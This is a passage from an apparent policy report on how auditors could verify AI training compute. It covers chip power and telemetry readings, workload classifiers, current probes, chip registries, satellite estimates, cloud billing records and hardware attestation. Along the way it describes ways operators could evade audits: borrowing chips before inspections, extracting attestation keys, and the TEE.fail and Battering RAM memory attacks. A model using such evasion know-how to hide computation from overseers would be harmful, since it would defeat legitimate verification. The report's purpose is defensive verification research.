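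An honest run can also use more energy than its declared FLOP would suggest, because the declared total may leave out repeated calculations.

### Chips that should be idle

Power readings are more useful for checking an operator's claim that chips were idle. Vercellino and colleagues measured servers with four H100s each at the National Laboratory of the Rockies. An idle H100 drew 72.5 watts, and one under a stress test drew 696 watts. A whole server drew about 420 watts when idle and about 2,800 watts when busy answering prompts. If an operator reported 20,000 of these chips as idle, their servers should draw about 2 megawatts, plus cooling. A reading of 14 megawatts would contradict the report, whatever the chips were calculating.

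The laboratory's researchers also used their measurements to simulate a year at a site with 2,840 of these servers and a rated power of 10 megawatts. The simulated site drew 3.56 megawatts when jobs occupied 40% of the servers on average, and 4.74 megawatts when they occupied 60%. If an operator declared 40% occupancy but the meter showed 4.74 megawatts, the declaration would leave about 570 occupied servers, with about 2,300 accelerators, unexplained.

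The simulated site never drew more than about 7.3 megawatts, even with every server occupied, because the jobs rarely pushed the chips to their rated power. A second simulation, of a site that served users, peaked at 80% of its rated power. A power reading well below a site's rated power therefore doesn't show that the operator had spare chips. The auditor should first measure what the site draws when it is idle and when it is fully occupied.

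The daily pattern of power use offers only weak evidence of the kind of work. In the simulation, power at the serving site rose after 9 in the morning and fell after 10 at night, in line with user demand. The site with training and fine-tuning jobs also had a daily pattern, because people submitted more jobs during the day. At 80% occupancy, both patterns faded. Neither simulated site had a single large run that used the whole site.

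### Counters as a measure of arithmetic

Chips also have counters that measure more directly how busy their arithmetic units are. Cankur, Austin and colleagues, in *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data*, used them to study a month of work on Perlmutter, a US supercomputer with 1,792 servers, each with four A100s. The operator's software read the counters every 10 seconds, and the researchers matched the readings to scheduler records for 75,703 jobs. They estimated each chip's speed by multiplying the share of time its arithmetic units were active by the units' peak speed. An auditor could add up such estimates over a run and compare the total with the declared compute.

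This shows that an operator can collect and store detailed counter data from more than 7,000 accelerators. But the auditor still has to know the number format to choose the right peak speed, and a counter that measures only how busy the arithmetic units were doesn't record the format.

Cankur and colleagues had good reason to remove jobs run from staff accounts, jobs shorter than three minutes, jobs that hardly used the chips, and readings that matched no job. An auditor would also need to keep this data, because readings that match no job may be the first sign of an undeclared run.

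A chip designed to count its own FLOP and protect the total from tampering would make most of these estimates unnecessary. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, says such metering still needs research and development. He cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop it, and then another four years to get enough of the new chips into use.

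### Recognising training from nine readings

To find out whether a chip's ordinary readings reveal what kind of work it is doing, Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, trained a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories. They used nine readings that NVIDIA chips already provide:

- the share of time in which the chip runs a program
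- the share of time in which it uses its memory
- the amount of memory in use
- power draw
- temperature
- the clock speed of the processor
- the clock speed of the memory
- data sent to the host computer
- data received from the host computer

None of these contains weights or training data, and reading them once a second doesn't measurably slow the chip. The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of those runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. They report 162 different workloads, but the categories in their table add up to 149.

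Their software divides the readings into 30-second windows and calculates 166 statistics for each, such as averages, variation and repeating patterns. A random forest, which combines the results of many simple decision trees, then classifies each window as training or not. It classified 98.2% of all windows correctly, detecting 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly flagging 3.06% of the others.

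The classifier also stayed above 99% accurate on ordinary workloads when the researchers tested it on a GPU model they had left out of the training data. But all nine GPU models came from NVIDIA, so the result may not apply to Google's chips. Classifiers trained on a single GPU model did much worse on others, particularly when trained on consumer chips and tested on data-centre ones.

Rahman and Tajdari argue that energy will remain a reliable clue because training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as only reading it. But a busy service can use as much power as training by processing more tokens. In the H100 measurements by Vercellino and colleagues, serving drew close to 2,800 watts per server, while image-model training on 16 servers fluctuated between about 750 and 3,000 watts per server. High power alone is a poor sign of training, so the classifier also needs the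 pattern of power use over time.

### One error rate across 100,000 chips

The 3.06% false-positive rate applies to each 30-second window. If 100,000 chips were all serving users, the classifier would wrongly flag about 3,060 of them per window, which adds up to nearly nine million false alarms a day. If 5,000 of the chips were secretly training, it would correctly flag about 4,945 of them in a window and wrongly flag about 2,900 of the others. If only 500 were training, 86% of the flags would be false.

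Combining windows would make the test much more accurate if the errors were independent. A rule that required three flags in a row would then wrongly flag an honest chip with probability 0.0306^3, or about three in 100,000, and would still catch 97% of training chips. Over an hour, or 120 windows, an honest chip would get about four flags and a training chip about 119, so the auditor could easily tell them apart.

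In practice, the errors are unlikely to be independent. If the classifier misclassifies a service as training once, it will probably do so again an hour later, and on every other chip that runs the service. The test included only 56 kinds of work other than training, so one or two of them could have caused most of the false alarms. If an honest operator ran one of these on its whole fleet, the classifier might flag all 100,000 chips, however long the auditor kept recording.

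A standard formula shows how quickly correlation reduces the value of extra readings. If any two of *n* readings have a correlation of *ρ*, their average is only as reliable as that of this many independent ones:

*effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)*

If errors have a correlation of 0.1, 120 windows provide about as much information as nine independent ones, and even 100,000 chips provide only as much as ten independent chips. Rahman and Tajdari don't report the correlation between errors, so an auditor can't yet calculate a false-alarm rate for a fleet from their results.

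An auditor should therefore group the flags by declared job. If all the flagged chips belong to one service, the auditor has one finding to explain rather than thousands. The operator could run the service on a few chips while the auditor watches. If the readings trigger the same flags, the classifier is probably making a mistake. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that temporary access to the operator's code could provide correctly labelled examples from the site's own work, which would make such a classifier more practical. The auditor can also raise the classifier's threshold to reduce false alarms, but will miss more training.

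### A probe on the power cable

The nine readings pass through software that the operator may control. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, instead measured the current outside the chip by clamping a probe around the wires that supplied a single H200. The probe responds to the magnetic field around the wires, and the researchers recorded its signal ten million times a second.

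The researchers made 930 ordinary five-second recordings, covering 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion weights and 25 other kinds of work. They recorded each model during inference and three forms of training. The classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy when tested only on models excluded from its training data.

The clearest sign of training was the weight update at the end of a step, which inference doesn't have. During the update, the chip mostly moves data in and out of its memory, so its arithmetic units have less to do and the current briefly dips. However, the inference recordings covered only reading prompts. Writing answers also depends heavily on memory speed, so it might produce a signal more like that of training, and the tests don't show whether the classifier could tell the two apart.

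| | Chip counters | Current probe |
|---|---|---|
| Readings per second | 1 | 10 million |
| Recording time | Usually 30 seconds; nearly as accurate with 5 | 5 seconds |
| Extra equipment | None | A probe and recorder for each chip measured |
| Access | Possible over a network | Inspectors on site |
| False reporting | Possible unless the chip protects its readings | Bypasses the operator's software, but the probe needs protection |
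| Hardware tested | Nine NVIDIA models, up to eight GPUs at a time | One H200 |

Neither study gives a price for a whole fleet. At two bytes per reading, 100,000 probes would produce two terabytes of data per second. But almost all the useful signal is at low frequencies, and the classifier was still 94.6% accurate with about 38,000 readings per second per probe, which would reduce the total to less than 8 gigabytes per second. An auditor could also use fewer probes and move them between randomly chosen chips. The probe could fit around the power cable of the H200 in the test, but accelerators mounted directly on a server board would need a different measuring point.

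The probe responds only to changes in the current, not to its steady level, so it can't replace an electricity meter for measuring how much energy the chip used.

Measuring power outside the chip can also help check the chip's own readings. Rahman and Tajdari compared one desktop GPU's reported power with readings from a meter at the wall plug. For ordinary workloads, each extra watt the GPU reported corresponded to 0.97 watts at the wall, plus a fixed 76 watts for the rest of the computer. If an operator's chips reported much less power than a meter on the rack measured, the auditor would have reason to distrust the chips' other readings.

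In both classifier studies, accuracy fell when the researchers deliberately disguised the workloads.

### Timed tests on untrusted chips

An auditor who trusts neither the chip nor the computer that controls it can instead give the chip a task and time the answer. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) tested several such tasks in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*. In one, the auditor sends a fresh random number, which the chip must use to generate two large matrices and then multiply them. The auditor can check the answer with much less work than the multiplication took. A chip that is already busy will usually answer late.

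Other tasks consist of many independent calculations or a long sequence in which each calculation needs the previous result. The researchers also tested whether data was in the chip's own memory, since fetching it from elsewhere takes longer. If a chip that the operator reports as idle can't fit the test data into its memory, other data is probably taking up the space.

A timely answer shows only that the chip had enough free capacity during the test, so the verifier has to send tasks at random times. If an answer is late, the chip may have been busy with unknown work, or the connection may have been slow. The tests also take computing time and electricity away from legitimate work. Monfared and colleagues describe the results as heuristic indicators, not proof. They would be most useful for choosing which supposedly idle chips to inspect.

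### From eight chips to a synchronised cluster

Both classifier studies used far fewer chips than a large training run. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight GPUs in one server, and Gargiulo and Kulp used one. The Perlmutter study covered thousands of GPUs, but it didn't test whether training could be detected, and 85% of its jobs used a single server.

A large run could produce different signals. A training step on Meta's largest clusters takes about 20 seconds, so a five-second recording would often miss the weight update, while every training recording in the H200 test included at least one. The update may also be much shorter. In full fine-tuning on the H200, one chip updated all of a model's weights, at least 4 billion, while each chip in Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B updated only about 25 million per step. The method might still work, because the classifier also recognised ordinary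 LoRA training, which changes only a small set of added weights. But an auditor couldn't assume 97% accuracy without testing on a large cluster.

Synchronisation might also make training easier to recognise. When thousands of chips calculate and wait together, their power draw rises and falls together. Vercellino and colleagues saw this on a small scale when they trained models on up to 16 servers with 64 GPUs. The swings in total power grew in proportion to the number of servers. When servers handle separate user requests, their swings should partly cancel out. The researchers also cite a study of cloud data centres in which training peaked within about 3% of the available power, while inference left about 21% unused.

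An auditor might therefore be able to recognise a large run from a fast meter on a row of racks or a whole building, without a probe on every chip. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that the rhythm of training steps in a power recording could help identify the kind of work, but they don't test this. Researchers would need to test it on recordings from clusters of thousands of chips, including some training a model and some serving a single large model across many servers.

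## Making sure no chips are missing from the count

An auditor could measure every chip in a declared cluster perfectly and still get the developer's total wrong, because other chips may have done part of the work. The missing compute can come from listed chips doing unreported work, from unlisted chips inside a known site, or from a site the auditor doesn't know about. The estimates below assume 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, since an operator hiding a run would want the faster format. One H100-hour yields about 2.85 × 10^18 FLOP under these assumptions, so a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 35 million H100-hours and a run of 10^25 takes about 3.5 million.

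### Balancing the chip-hours

Compute accounting treats a site's chip-hours like money in a ledger:

*unexplained chip-hours = available chip-hours − declared jobs − maintenance − idle time*

A site with 100,000 H100s has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. An invented but plausible balance might look like this:

| Entry | Million chip-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Available: 100,000 chips × 720 hours | 72.0 | 100% |
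| Declared training | 36.0 | 50% |
| Serving users | 18.0 | 25% |
| Experiments and small jobs | 7.2 | 10% |
| Maintenance and repairs | 2.9 | 4% |
| Idle | 4.3 | 6% |
| Unexplained | 3.6 | 5% |

The unexplained 5% could support a run of about 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP in a month, enough to reach the EU threshold, or 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. If the chips were GB200s, both figures would be about two and a half times as large.

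The lower the threshold, the more precise the balance has to be. Over 90 days, this site could fit a run of 10^26 FLOP into 16% of its chip-hours and a run of 10^25 into 1.6%. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for MIRI, would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP. To rule out a run of that size, the auditor would have to account for all but 0.16% of the chip-hours.

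The auditor should also ask for a timeline of the unexplained hours, not just their sum. The 3.6 million hours could be 5,000 chips working all month, or the whole site working for 36 hours during a supposed shutdown. Gaps of a few minutes between jobs, scattered over thousands of chips, would be much less useful for training, because a job needs time to load its weights and start.

An operator can also hide work under the other entries. The auditor can check chips listed as idle against power readings, and servers listed as under maintenance against repair tickets. Declared training is harder to check, because an operator could exaggerate the time lost to failures and use the excess for other work. The auditor therefore has to rerun parts of a sample of the declared jobs.

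Baker and colleagues propose checking the total against power readings. These readings can't resolve a 5% remainder, because in the A100 tests they could miss hidden work of about that size even in the most favourable case.

### Counting the chips in a building

The ledger starts from the number of chips the operator lists, so it can balance even when that number is wrong. If the operator has 105,000 chips and lists 100,000, it can account honestly for every listed hour while the other 5,000 chips run all month. Those chips supply 3.6 million chip-hours, the same amount as the unexplained 5%.

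*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* sets out a low-tech count that inspectors could begin without waiting for new hardware. Countries report which data centres house AI chips and how many each has. A registry records the owner and location. Inspectors then visit and check that a random sample of the expected chips is present.

Checking that sample can reveal listed chips that have left the building, but not unlisted ones, because inspectors only look for chips on the list. They also have to choose positions on the data-centre floor and check the serial numbers they find there against the list. If 5% of the racks are unlisted, checking 59 random racks gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. If 1% are unlisted, it takes about 300 racks to get the same chance. A cluster of 100,000 chips fills only about 1,400 GB200 racks, so inspectors could count every rack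 and check serial numbers in a sample.

The inspectors need a floor plan and access to every room, because unlisted racks may be behind a locked door or among ordinary servers. The MIRI draft asks countries to avoid keeping AI chips alongside unrelated computers, partly for this reason. The cable map and switch count can also point to racks that aren't on the list.

Measuring electricity use is less helpful for finding unlisted chips. An extra 5,000 GB200s would draw about 10 megawatts, compared with 208 megawatts for the 100,000 on the list. Epoch AI finds that large AI data centres typically average 60–80% of their power capacity, so the extra load could fit within the normal variation.

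A count is also accurate only for the day of the visit. An operator could send 5,000 chips to a secret site and, before each inspection, borrow replacements from another declared site. If inspectors visit the two declared sites a week apart, they may count the same chips twice. They can prevent this by counting both sites on the same day or by putting tamper-evident seals on the racks.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests using perimeter controls and cameras that watch the chips between visits, and cites nuclear weapons treaties as a precedent for such shared monitoring. Moving 5,000 GB200s means moving about 70 racks or 1,250 trays, which would be hard to hide from a working camera. The main obstacle is political, since a state has to let foreign inspectors into the building or accept continuous monitoring.

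The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would also require 14 days' notice of any chip transfer, approval from an international technical body, and a chance for inspectors to watch. Countries would update their registers at least every 90 days. Broken chips would count as working ones until the technical body certified their destruction, and nobody could salvage parts from them without permission. Otherwise an operator could write off 1,000 chips as faulty, repair them and install them somewhere else.

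### Following chips from the factory

To find an undeclared site, an auditor can look for chips that left the factory but were never declared. Scher and colleagues' *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes collecting several years of sales records from chip designers, server makers and distributors, and comparing them with the declared clusters. The number of sources is manageable because, according to the paper, fewer than 20 factories make cutting-edge AI chips.

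To find missing chips, a verifier subtracts the chips declared and the chips destroyed from the chips sold. The public figures are much too rough for this. Epoch AI's totals rest on financial reports and analyst estimates, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The world had roughly 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If a verifier failed to account for 1% of them, the missing chips could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about a week if gathered in one cluster.

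Smuggling makes the gap larger. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. Even 100,000 H100s could perform 10^26 FLOP in 15 days. Sales records show who first bought the chips, but not who has them after an unreported resale. Ansari describes research that uses customs data to identify the countries such chips pass through.

A chip registry would replace these estimates with serial numbers. Each new chip would get an entry at the factory, and its owners would report every sale, move and disposal. Setting one up should take less than a year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. The registry would be most complete for new chips, because nobody has centrally tracked the millions already in use.

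### Checking where a chip is

Chips could also report their own location. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. The signature shows which chip replied, and the delay sets a limit on its distance. No signal can travel faster than light, so if a reply comes back over fibre after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. Slow equipment on the route can make a chip seem further away than it is, but never closer. The verifier can narrow down the region by timing replies to several servers.

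Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years, and considers the software version a near-term option. H100s already have a protected area that could hold the key. The key is the weak point, because anyone who extracts it can put it in another machine, which then answers from the declared address while the real chip works elsewhere. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers existing chips probably insecure against the most capable states, and estimates that better ones would take at least two years.

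Location checks would also require owners of existing chips to install new firmware, which they could choose not to do. A chip at a secret site can stay disconnected, so a location check can't find it. But together with a registry, the check can show which chips have stopped responding, and inspectors can ask the owners to show them those chips.

In the United States, location verification has come up mainly as a way to enforce export controls. Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, proposed requiring it on export-controlled AI chips. As of April 2026, according to Ansari, the controls themselves gave officials no way to detect chips diverted through third countries. A rule limited to exports would help track smuggled chips, but it wouldn't help an auditor check whether an American developer had used a second cluster at home.

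### What satellites and power lines can reveal

Large data centres are hard to hide from above. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes three features that together distinguish them from warehouses and factories: cooling equipment on the roof or beside the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Epoch AI counts the cooling units and measures their fans to estimate how much heat they can remove. It uses this estimate to calculate the power of the computing equipment, and then the number of chips.

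Analysts also use construction permits and company statements to estimate a site's power. For the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave between 139 and 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

This work has grown quickly. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. By September 2026, the figures were 86 sites and 44%, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The latest estimate is 46%, with a 90% range of 30–79% because the world total is uncertain. The public database therefore doesn't cover about 20% to 70% of the world's AI compute.

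For the sites it covers, Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. A site estimated at 100 megawatts of computing equipment would therefore usually have between 71 and 140 megawatts. If it used H100s, it could have about 49,000 to 96,000 chips. An auditor can use such a range to show that a declaration is badly wrong, but not to detect 5,000 extra chips.

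The method also depends on recognising the equipment. When Epoch AI's researchers mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, their model gave 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for the building. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious external cooling, yet one can hold tens of thousands of chips. The researchers usually have to infer the chip type from what the owner was buying at the time, and they often can't find out who uses a site or how much of it they use. A site in the database may not be a single cluster, because Epoch AI groups buildings within roughly 10 kilometres of each other, whether or not a network connects them.

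Epoch AI warns that its database may miss many sites below 100 megawatts. A site with 100 megawatts of computing equipment could run about 48,000 GB200s, which would complete 10^26 FLOP in 12 days. Sites missing from the database can therefore be large enough that an auditor needs to count them.

Governments have better tools. They can task their own satellites, and domestic authorities can obtain electricity records and send inspectors to any large user. Scher and colleagues would have inspectors visit aluminium smelters and desalination plants, since these already have power lines large enough for a hidden data centre. They judge how useful each method is for international verification at different cluster sizes:

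| Cluster, in H100-equivalents | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Satellite and aerial images | Power data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.5 days | 15 days | Very useful | Very useful |
| 10,000 | 15 days | 5 months | Very useful | Very useful |
| 1,000 | 5 months | 4 years | Somewhat useful | Not useful |
| 100 | 4 years | 40 years | Not useful | Not useful |

The times use this section's assumptions, and the ratings are expert judgement, not test results. MIRI's publications disagree about clusters in the middle of the size range. The draft agreement says intelligence services can probably find data centres with about 10,000 H100-equivalents. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that searches will be effective only above about 50,000 chips, and describes smaller sites as too easy to hide. Both documents rely mainly on tracking the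 chips. For small clusters, Scher and colleagues consider sales records and whistleblowers far more useful than images.

### One run, several companies' records

An auditor can also miss a run even when every chip is listed somewhere. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their computing capacity, so the auditor may have to combine several companies' records to account for one run.

| Holder | Records | What they leave out |
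|---|---|---|
| Chip designers and server makers | Serial numbers, first buyer | Later sales and moves |
| Data-centre owner | Power use, equipment entering and leaving | Who used the chips, if a cloud company rents the building |
| Cloud provider | Customer, chip type, chip-hours, network layout | The customer's chips at other providers, and usually the content of the job |
| Developer | Job names, settings, checkpoints, token counts | Nothing in principle, but it has the most reason to omit something |

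Ansari rates providers' billing records as usable now, but says their main limitation is that each provider's records cover only the compute it supplied. He describes a proposal for each provider to add up a customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's code. If warnings start at 50% and a developer uses 4 × 10^25 FLOP at each of three providers, its total of 1.2 × 10^26 exceeds the American threshold of 10^26, but no provider issues a warning because each sees only 40% of the threshold.

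To add up the records, an auditor first needs to know which ones belong to the same customer. A developer may rent through a subsidiary or a partner, so providers have to record who ultimately owns and controls each customer. The auditor then has to convert the chip-hours to a common unit, because chips differ in speed. Anthropic uses NVIDIA chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium2, and according to Epoch AI, a Trainium2 has about two-thirds of the 8-bit speed of NVIDIA's H100.

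Each customer's total hours are an upper limit on any one run, because most of the hours went to other work. The auditor needs the developer's job records to tell which hours went to which model. If training moved from one provider to another, the hash of the last checkpoint at the old site should match the hash of the starting weights at the new one. If copies of the model trained at several sites at once, their weights should match after each exchange between sites.

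Accounting conventions can lead an auditor to miss chips or count them twice. Cloud companies run Anthropic's and OpenAI's models for their own customers. Anthropic pays for the compute used this way, so it appears in Anthropic's cloud bill. OpenAI didn't pay for the compute Microsoft used this way, which Epoch AI estimates at up to a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. An auditor who requested "all compute the developer paid for" would therefore get this work from Anthropic but not from OpenAI. Chips that Google rents to Anthropic can also be included in both Google's and Anthropic's totals.

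Outside estimates are too uncertain to replace these records. Using power figures, Epoch AI calculates that OpenAI had between 1.25 and 2.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The 0.94 million H100-equivalents between those figures could complete 10^26 FLOP in less than two days. The evidence on Anthropic conflicts. A leaked OpenAI memo put Anthropic's capacity at about three-quarters of OpenAI's, while press reports put its spending on cloud compute at only 42% of OpenAI's.

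The auditor should also check the developer's list of providers against its payments to make sure none is missing. This check has to be detailed, because a rough one could easily miss smaller providers. At $1.95 per H100-hour, Epoch AI's estimate of what Anthropic paid in 2024, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $68 million, or 1% of the $6.8 billion that Anthropic reportedly spent on cloud compute in 2025. Providers owe their customers confidentiality, so the simplest arrangement is for the developer to authorise all of them to send their records directly to the auditor.

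### Which clusters are small enough to leave out

No auditor can inspect every computer with an AI chip, so a reporting rule needs a minimum size. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports on clusters of the size Ansari summarises below. The MIRI draft would require monitoring of much smaller clusters.

| | US order of 2023 | MIRI draft of 2025 |
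|---|---|---|
| Computing speed | More than 10^20 operations per second | More than 16 H100-equivalents, or 1.6 × 10^16 at 16 bits |
| Same speed in H100s | About 50,000 at 8 bits | 16 |
| Memory | No test | More than 1,280 GB is enough by itself |
| Network | Must also exceed 100 Gb/s | Chips count together if they share a site, have links above 25 Gb/s, or run a job together |
| Time for the largest exempt cluster to reach 10^26 FLOP | 29 days | 250 years |

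A cluster just below the order's reporting limit could have exceeded today's American threshold in a month and the EU's in three days without being reported. The reports would have identified the largest sites, but they couldn't have shown that a developer stayed below either threshold.

Scher and colleagues chose 16 because a cluster of that size takes about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, where their treaty starts to require approval, and two years to reach the ban at 10^24 FLOP. Two ordinary H100 servers reach this size, and adding a third exceeds it. Two servers cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists would hardly be affected.

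One reason for a low limit is that small clusters can work together. Ansari reports that startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that cheating states would train this way, even though it is less efficient, and concludes that monitoring may have to include fairly small sites. A second reason is that better training methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability by about a factor of three each year. To keep the same control over capabilities, a limit of 16 chips would have to fall below one within three years. This second reason matters less for a law with a fixed FLOP threshold, because the threshold is based on operations rather than capability.

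As the size limit for clusters falls, the number of owners grows quickly and they become harder to find. The MIRI draft expects to register all clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day and those above 1,000 by the tenth, but allows two years for those between 16 and 100. It acknowledges that even a limit of 16 will be challenging to enforce. A low limit also brings universities and small companies under monitoring, although most of the world's AI chips are in a few large facilities.

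The auditor can base the cut-off on the compute threshold being checked. An operator needs about 4,000 H100-equivalents to reach 10^26 FLOP within a year, 400 to reach 10^25, and 40 to reach the MIRI draft's threshold of 10^24. An auditor enforcing an American state law with a 10^26 threshold could therefore leave out an isolated cluster of 1,000 H100s, but one enforcing the EU's 10^25 threshold could not. These figures apply to the total number of unmonitored chips that could share a run, so ten exempt clusters of 1,000 H100s would together exceed even the 4,000 needed for 10^26. Before leaving such clusters out, the auditor has to check who controls them and how fast the links between them are.

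## Trusting the measurements without exposing the developer's secrets

The operator controls the machines that produce almost all of this evidence. It could change a log, alter a chip's readings or give the verifier a false copy of its network traffic. The verifier therefore wants to see the original data, but that data contains the developer's most valuable secrets. Repeating even a small part of a training run requires nearly everything a rival would need to continue the run. The traffic on a cluster's outside links also includes customers' prompts and answers.

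Hashes solve part of the problem by committing the operator to its data without revealing it. But some device has to calculate the hash correctly, and someone eventually has to check a sample of the data against the operator's claims.

An auditor can check the operator's records, the chips can sign their own readings, or the verifier can install instruments that both sides check.

| | Records checked by an auditor | Readings signed by the chip | Instruments checked by both sides |
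|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the verifier must trust | The operator's staff, except where the auditor checks their records | The chip makers, and whoever guards the chips | The makers of its own equipment, and the guards |
| What the operator discloses | Whatever the auditor reads, under a duty of confidentiality | A signed result | Hashes and an agreed result |
| Cost | Staff time and some repeated training | Target of 1–2% of the data centre's cost, or 5% if regulation requires it | Target below 10% of the hardware's cost, ideally below 1% |
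| Readiness | Usable now | Chips can identify their software now, but can't yet securely count FLOP | Many parts exist, but nobody has built the whole system |

### Records checked by an auditor

A company under domestic law can let an auditor read its job logs, bills and checkpoints on site and watch it repeat selected training steps on its own chips. The auditor sees some secrets but takes away only conclusions. This arrangement needs no new hardware, but a dishonest operator could show the auditor false records or fake the repeated steps.

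In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) suggest that trusted intermediaries such as cloud providers could verify how developers use chips under domestic rules. A provider already holds the customer's data on its machines, so with the customer's permission it could rerun a few training steps there and send the regulator only the result. This wouldn't work for Google or Meta when they train on their own chips, because the provider and the developer would be the same company. Petrie and Aarne also doubt that rival states could find an intermediary they would all trust with such detailed access.

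### Readings signed by the chip

Remote attestation lets a verifier check remotely which software a chip has loaded. As Ruiloba Portilla (2025) explains in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI*, the chip signs measurements of its firmware and settings with a private key stored inside it. The verifier checks the signature with the matching public key and compares the measurements with those of approved software. The private key is the main vulnerability, as it is in location checks.

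Confidential computing combines attestation with a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that the operator's other software can't read or change. The operator could run an agreed auditing program on its secret data inside this area. Attestation would show that the agreed program ran, and only the program's result would leave the area.

Ruiloba Portilla describes two ways to produce the records for such a program. The training servers can run entirely in sealed areas and sign records of their own activity, which gives strong evidence but may be too expensive at scale. Alternatively, the servers can keep ordinary logs while a separate sealed cluster repeats a random sample of the work, which is cheaper but can miss rare cheating. In both cases, someone also has to check the auditing program, since an error in it could affect every result.

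Current chips have some of the necessary features. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 encrypts data on its way to and from the host processor, but not data in its own memory or on the NVLink connections to other chips. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how the Blackwell generation protects both. The verifier must also trust the host processor, usually an Intel or AMD chip. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) explains that the protected virtual machine on that processor holds the sensitive code before it reaches the GPU and has full control over the GPU's configuration.

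Attestation identifies software but doesn't count operations. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding secure meters that would give auditors signed totals. Today's chips have counters for arithmetic, but the user can reset them. A secure total must never decrease, and it must survive a power cut. Saving every change would wear out the chip's permanent memory, so the chip could save the total once an hour and use a small backup charge to save the last value if the power fails.

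An auditor needs the total for a whole run, which may involve thousands of chips. O'Gara and colleagues list getting sealed areas to work together across many servers as an open research problem. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes placing a "guarantee processor" between each AI chip and the outside world, with both inside a tamper-proof enclosure. These processors would combine their signed readings and could certify that training a model took less than a given number of FLOP without revealing the exact figure. This would show that the run stayed below a legal threshold, provided that no chips outside the system took part. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues are confident that some version can work, but expect early versions to compromise on security.

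Petrie and Aarne estimate that building this into the leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that it would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years for developers to stop using older chips for their most advanced models. A manufacturer that started now would reach that point between mid-2030 and 2034. They had hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, but the redesign would have missed that date even if work had begun when they published. Firmware updates or replacement network cards would be faster. But new firmware relies on whatever protection the chip already has, and an attacker may find it easier to disconnect a network card than a feature built into the chip.

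### When the owner can open the machine

Cloud customers use confidential computing to protect their data from other people, including the provider's staff. In a compute audit, the suspect is the machine's owner, who can take the machine apart.

According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), two attacks disclosed in 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, place a small device between a server's memory module and its slot. The processors they target always encrypt the same data at the same address the same way. TEE.fail uses these repetitions to work out secrets, while Battering RAM makes several addresses lead to the same place in memory. The remedy is to change the processor's encryption circuits. The attacks target the host's memory rather than the GPU's, but the GPU's protection depends on the host.

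Some research on attestation doesn't cover this threat. *PAL*M* (2026), a method for certifying properties of large models, explicitly excludes attacks on memory connections and physical swapping of GPUs. Its guarantees may suit a customer who trusts the data centre's owner, but not a verifier who doesn't.

*TEE Anchor* notes that the attacks require physical access, so a tightly guarded data centre resists them better, provided the guards don't work for the attacker. Aarne, in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, addresses this problem by extending attestation to the whole data centre and adding tamper-evident cameras that outsiders can access and entry controls that they can verify. He argues that much of the technology already exists in separate pieces, but that it needs more development and precise standards before a law or treaty can require it.

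The number of chips in a large run also helps the verifier. If every chip has its own key, an operator that wants to falsify the readings of 5,000 chips has to tamper with all of them. If opening an enclosure leaves visible damage, random inspections would probably find at least one that had been opened. For this reason, Petrie and Aarne consider a tamper-evident enclosure sufficient for checking past use. A promise about future use needs an enclosure that disables the chip during an attack, because an owner that no longer cares about getting caught could otherwise break in and keep using the chip.

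Sampling is less likely to catch an operator who needs to alter only a few chips. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few such chips could secretly carry gradients between clusters that are supposed to be separate.

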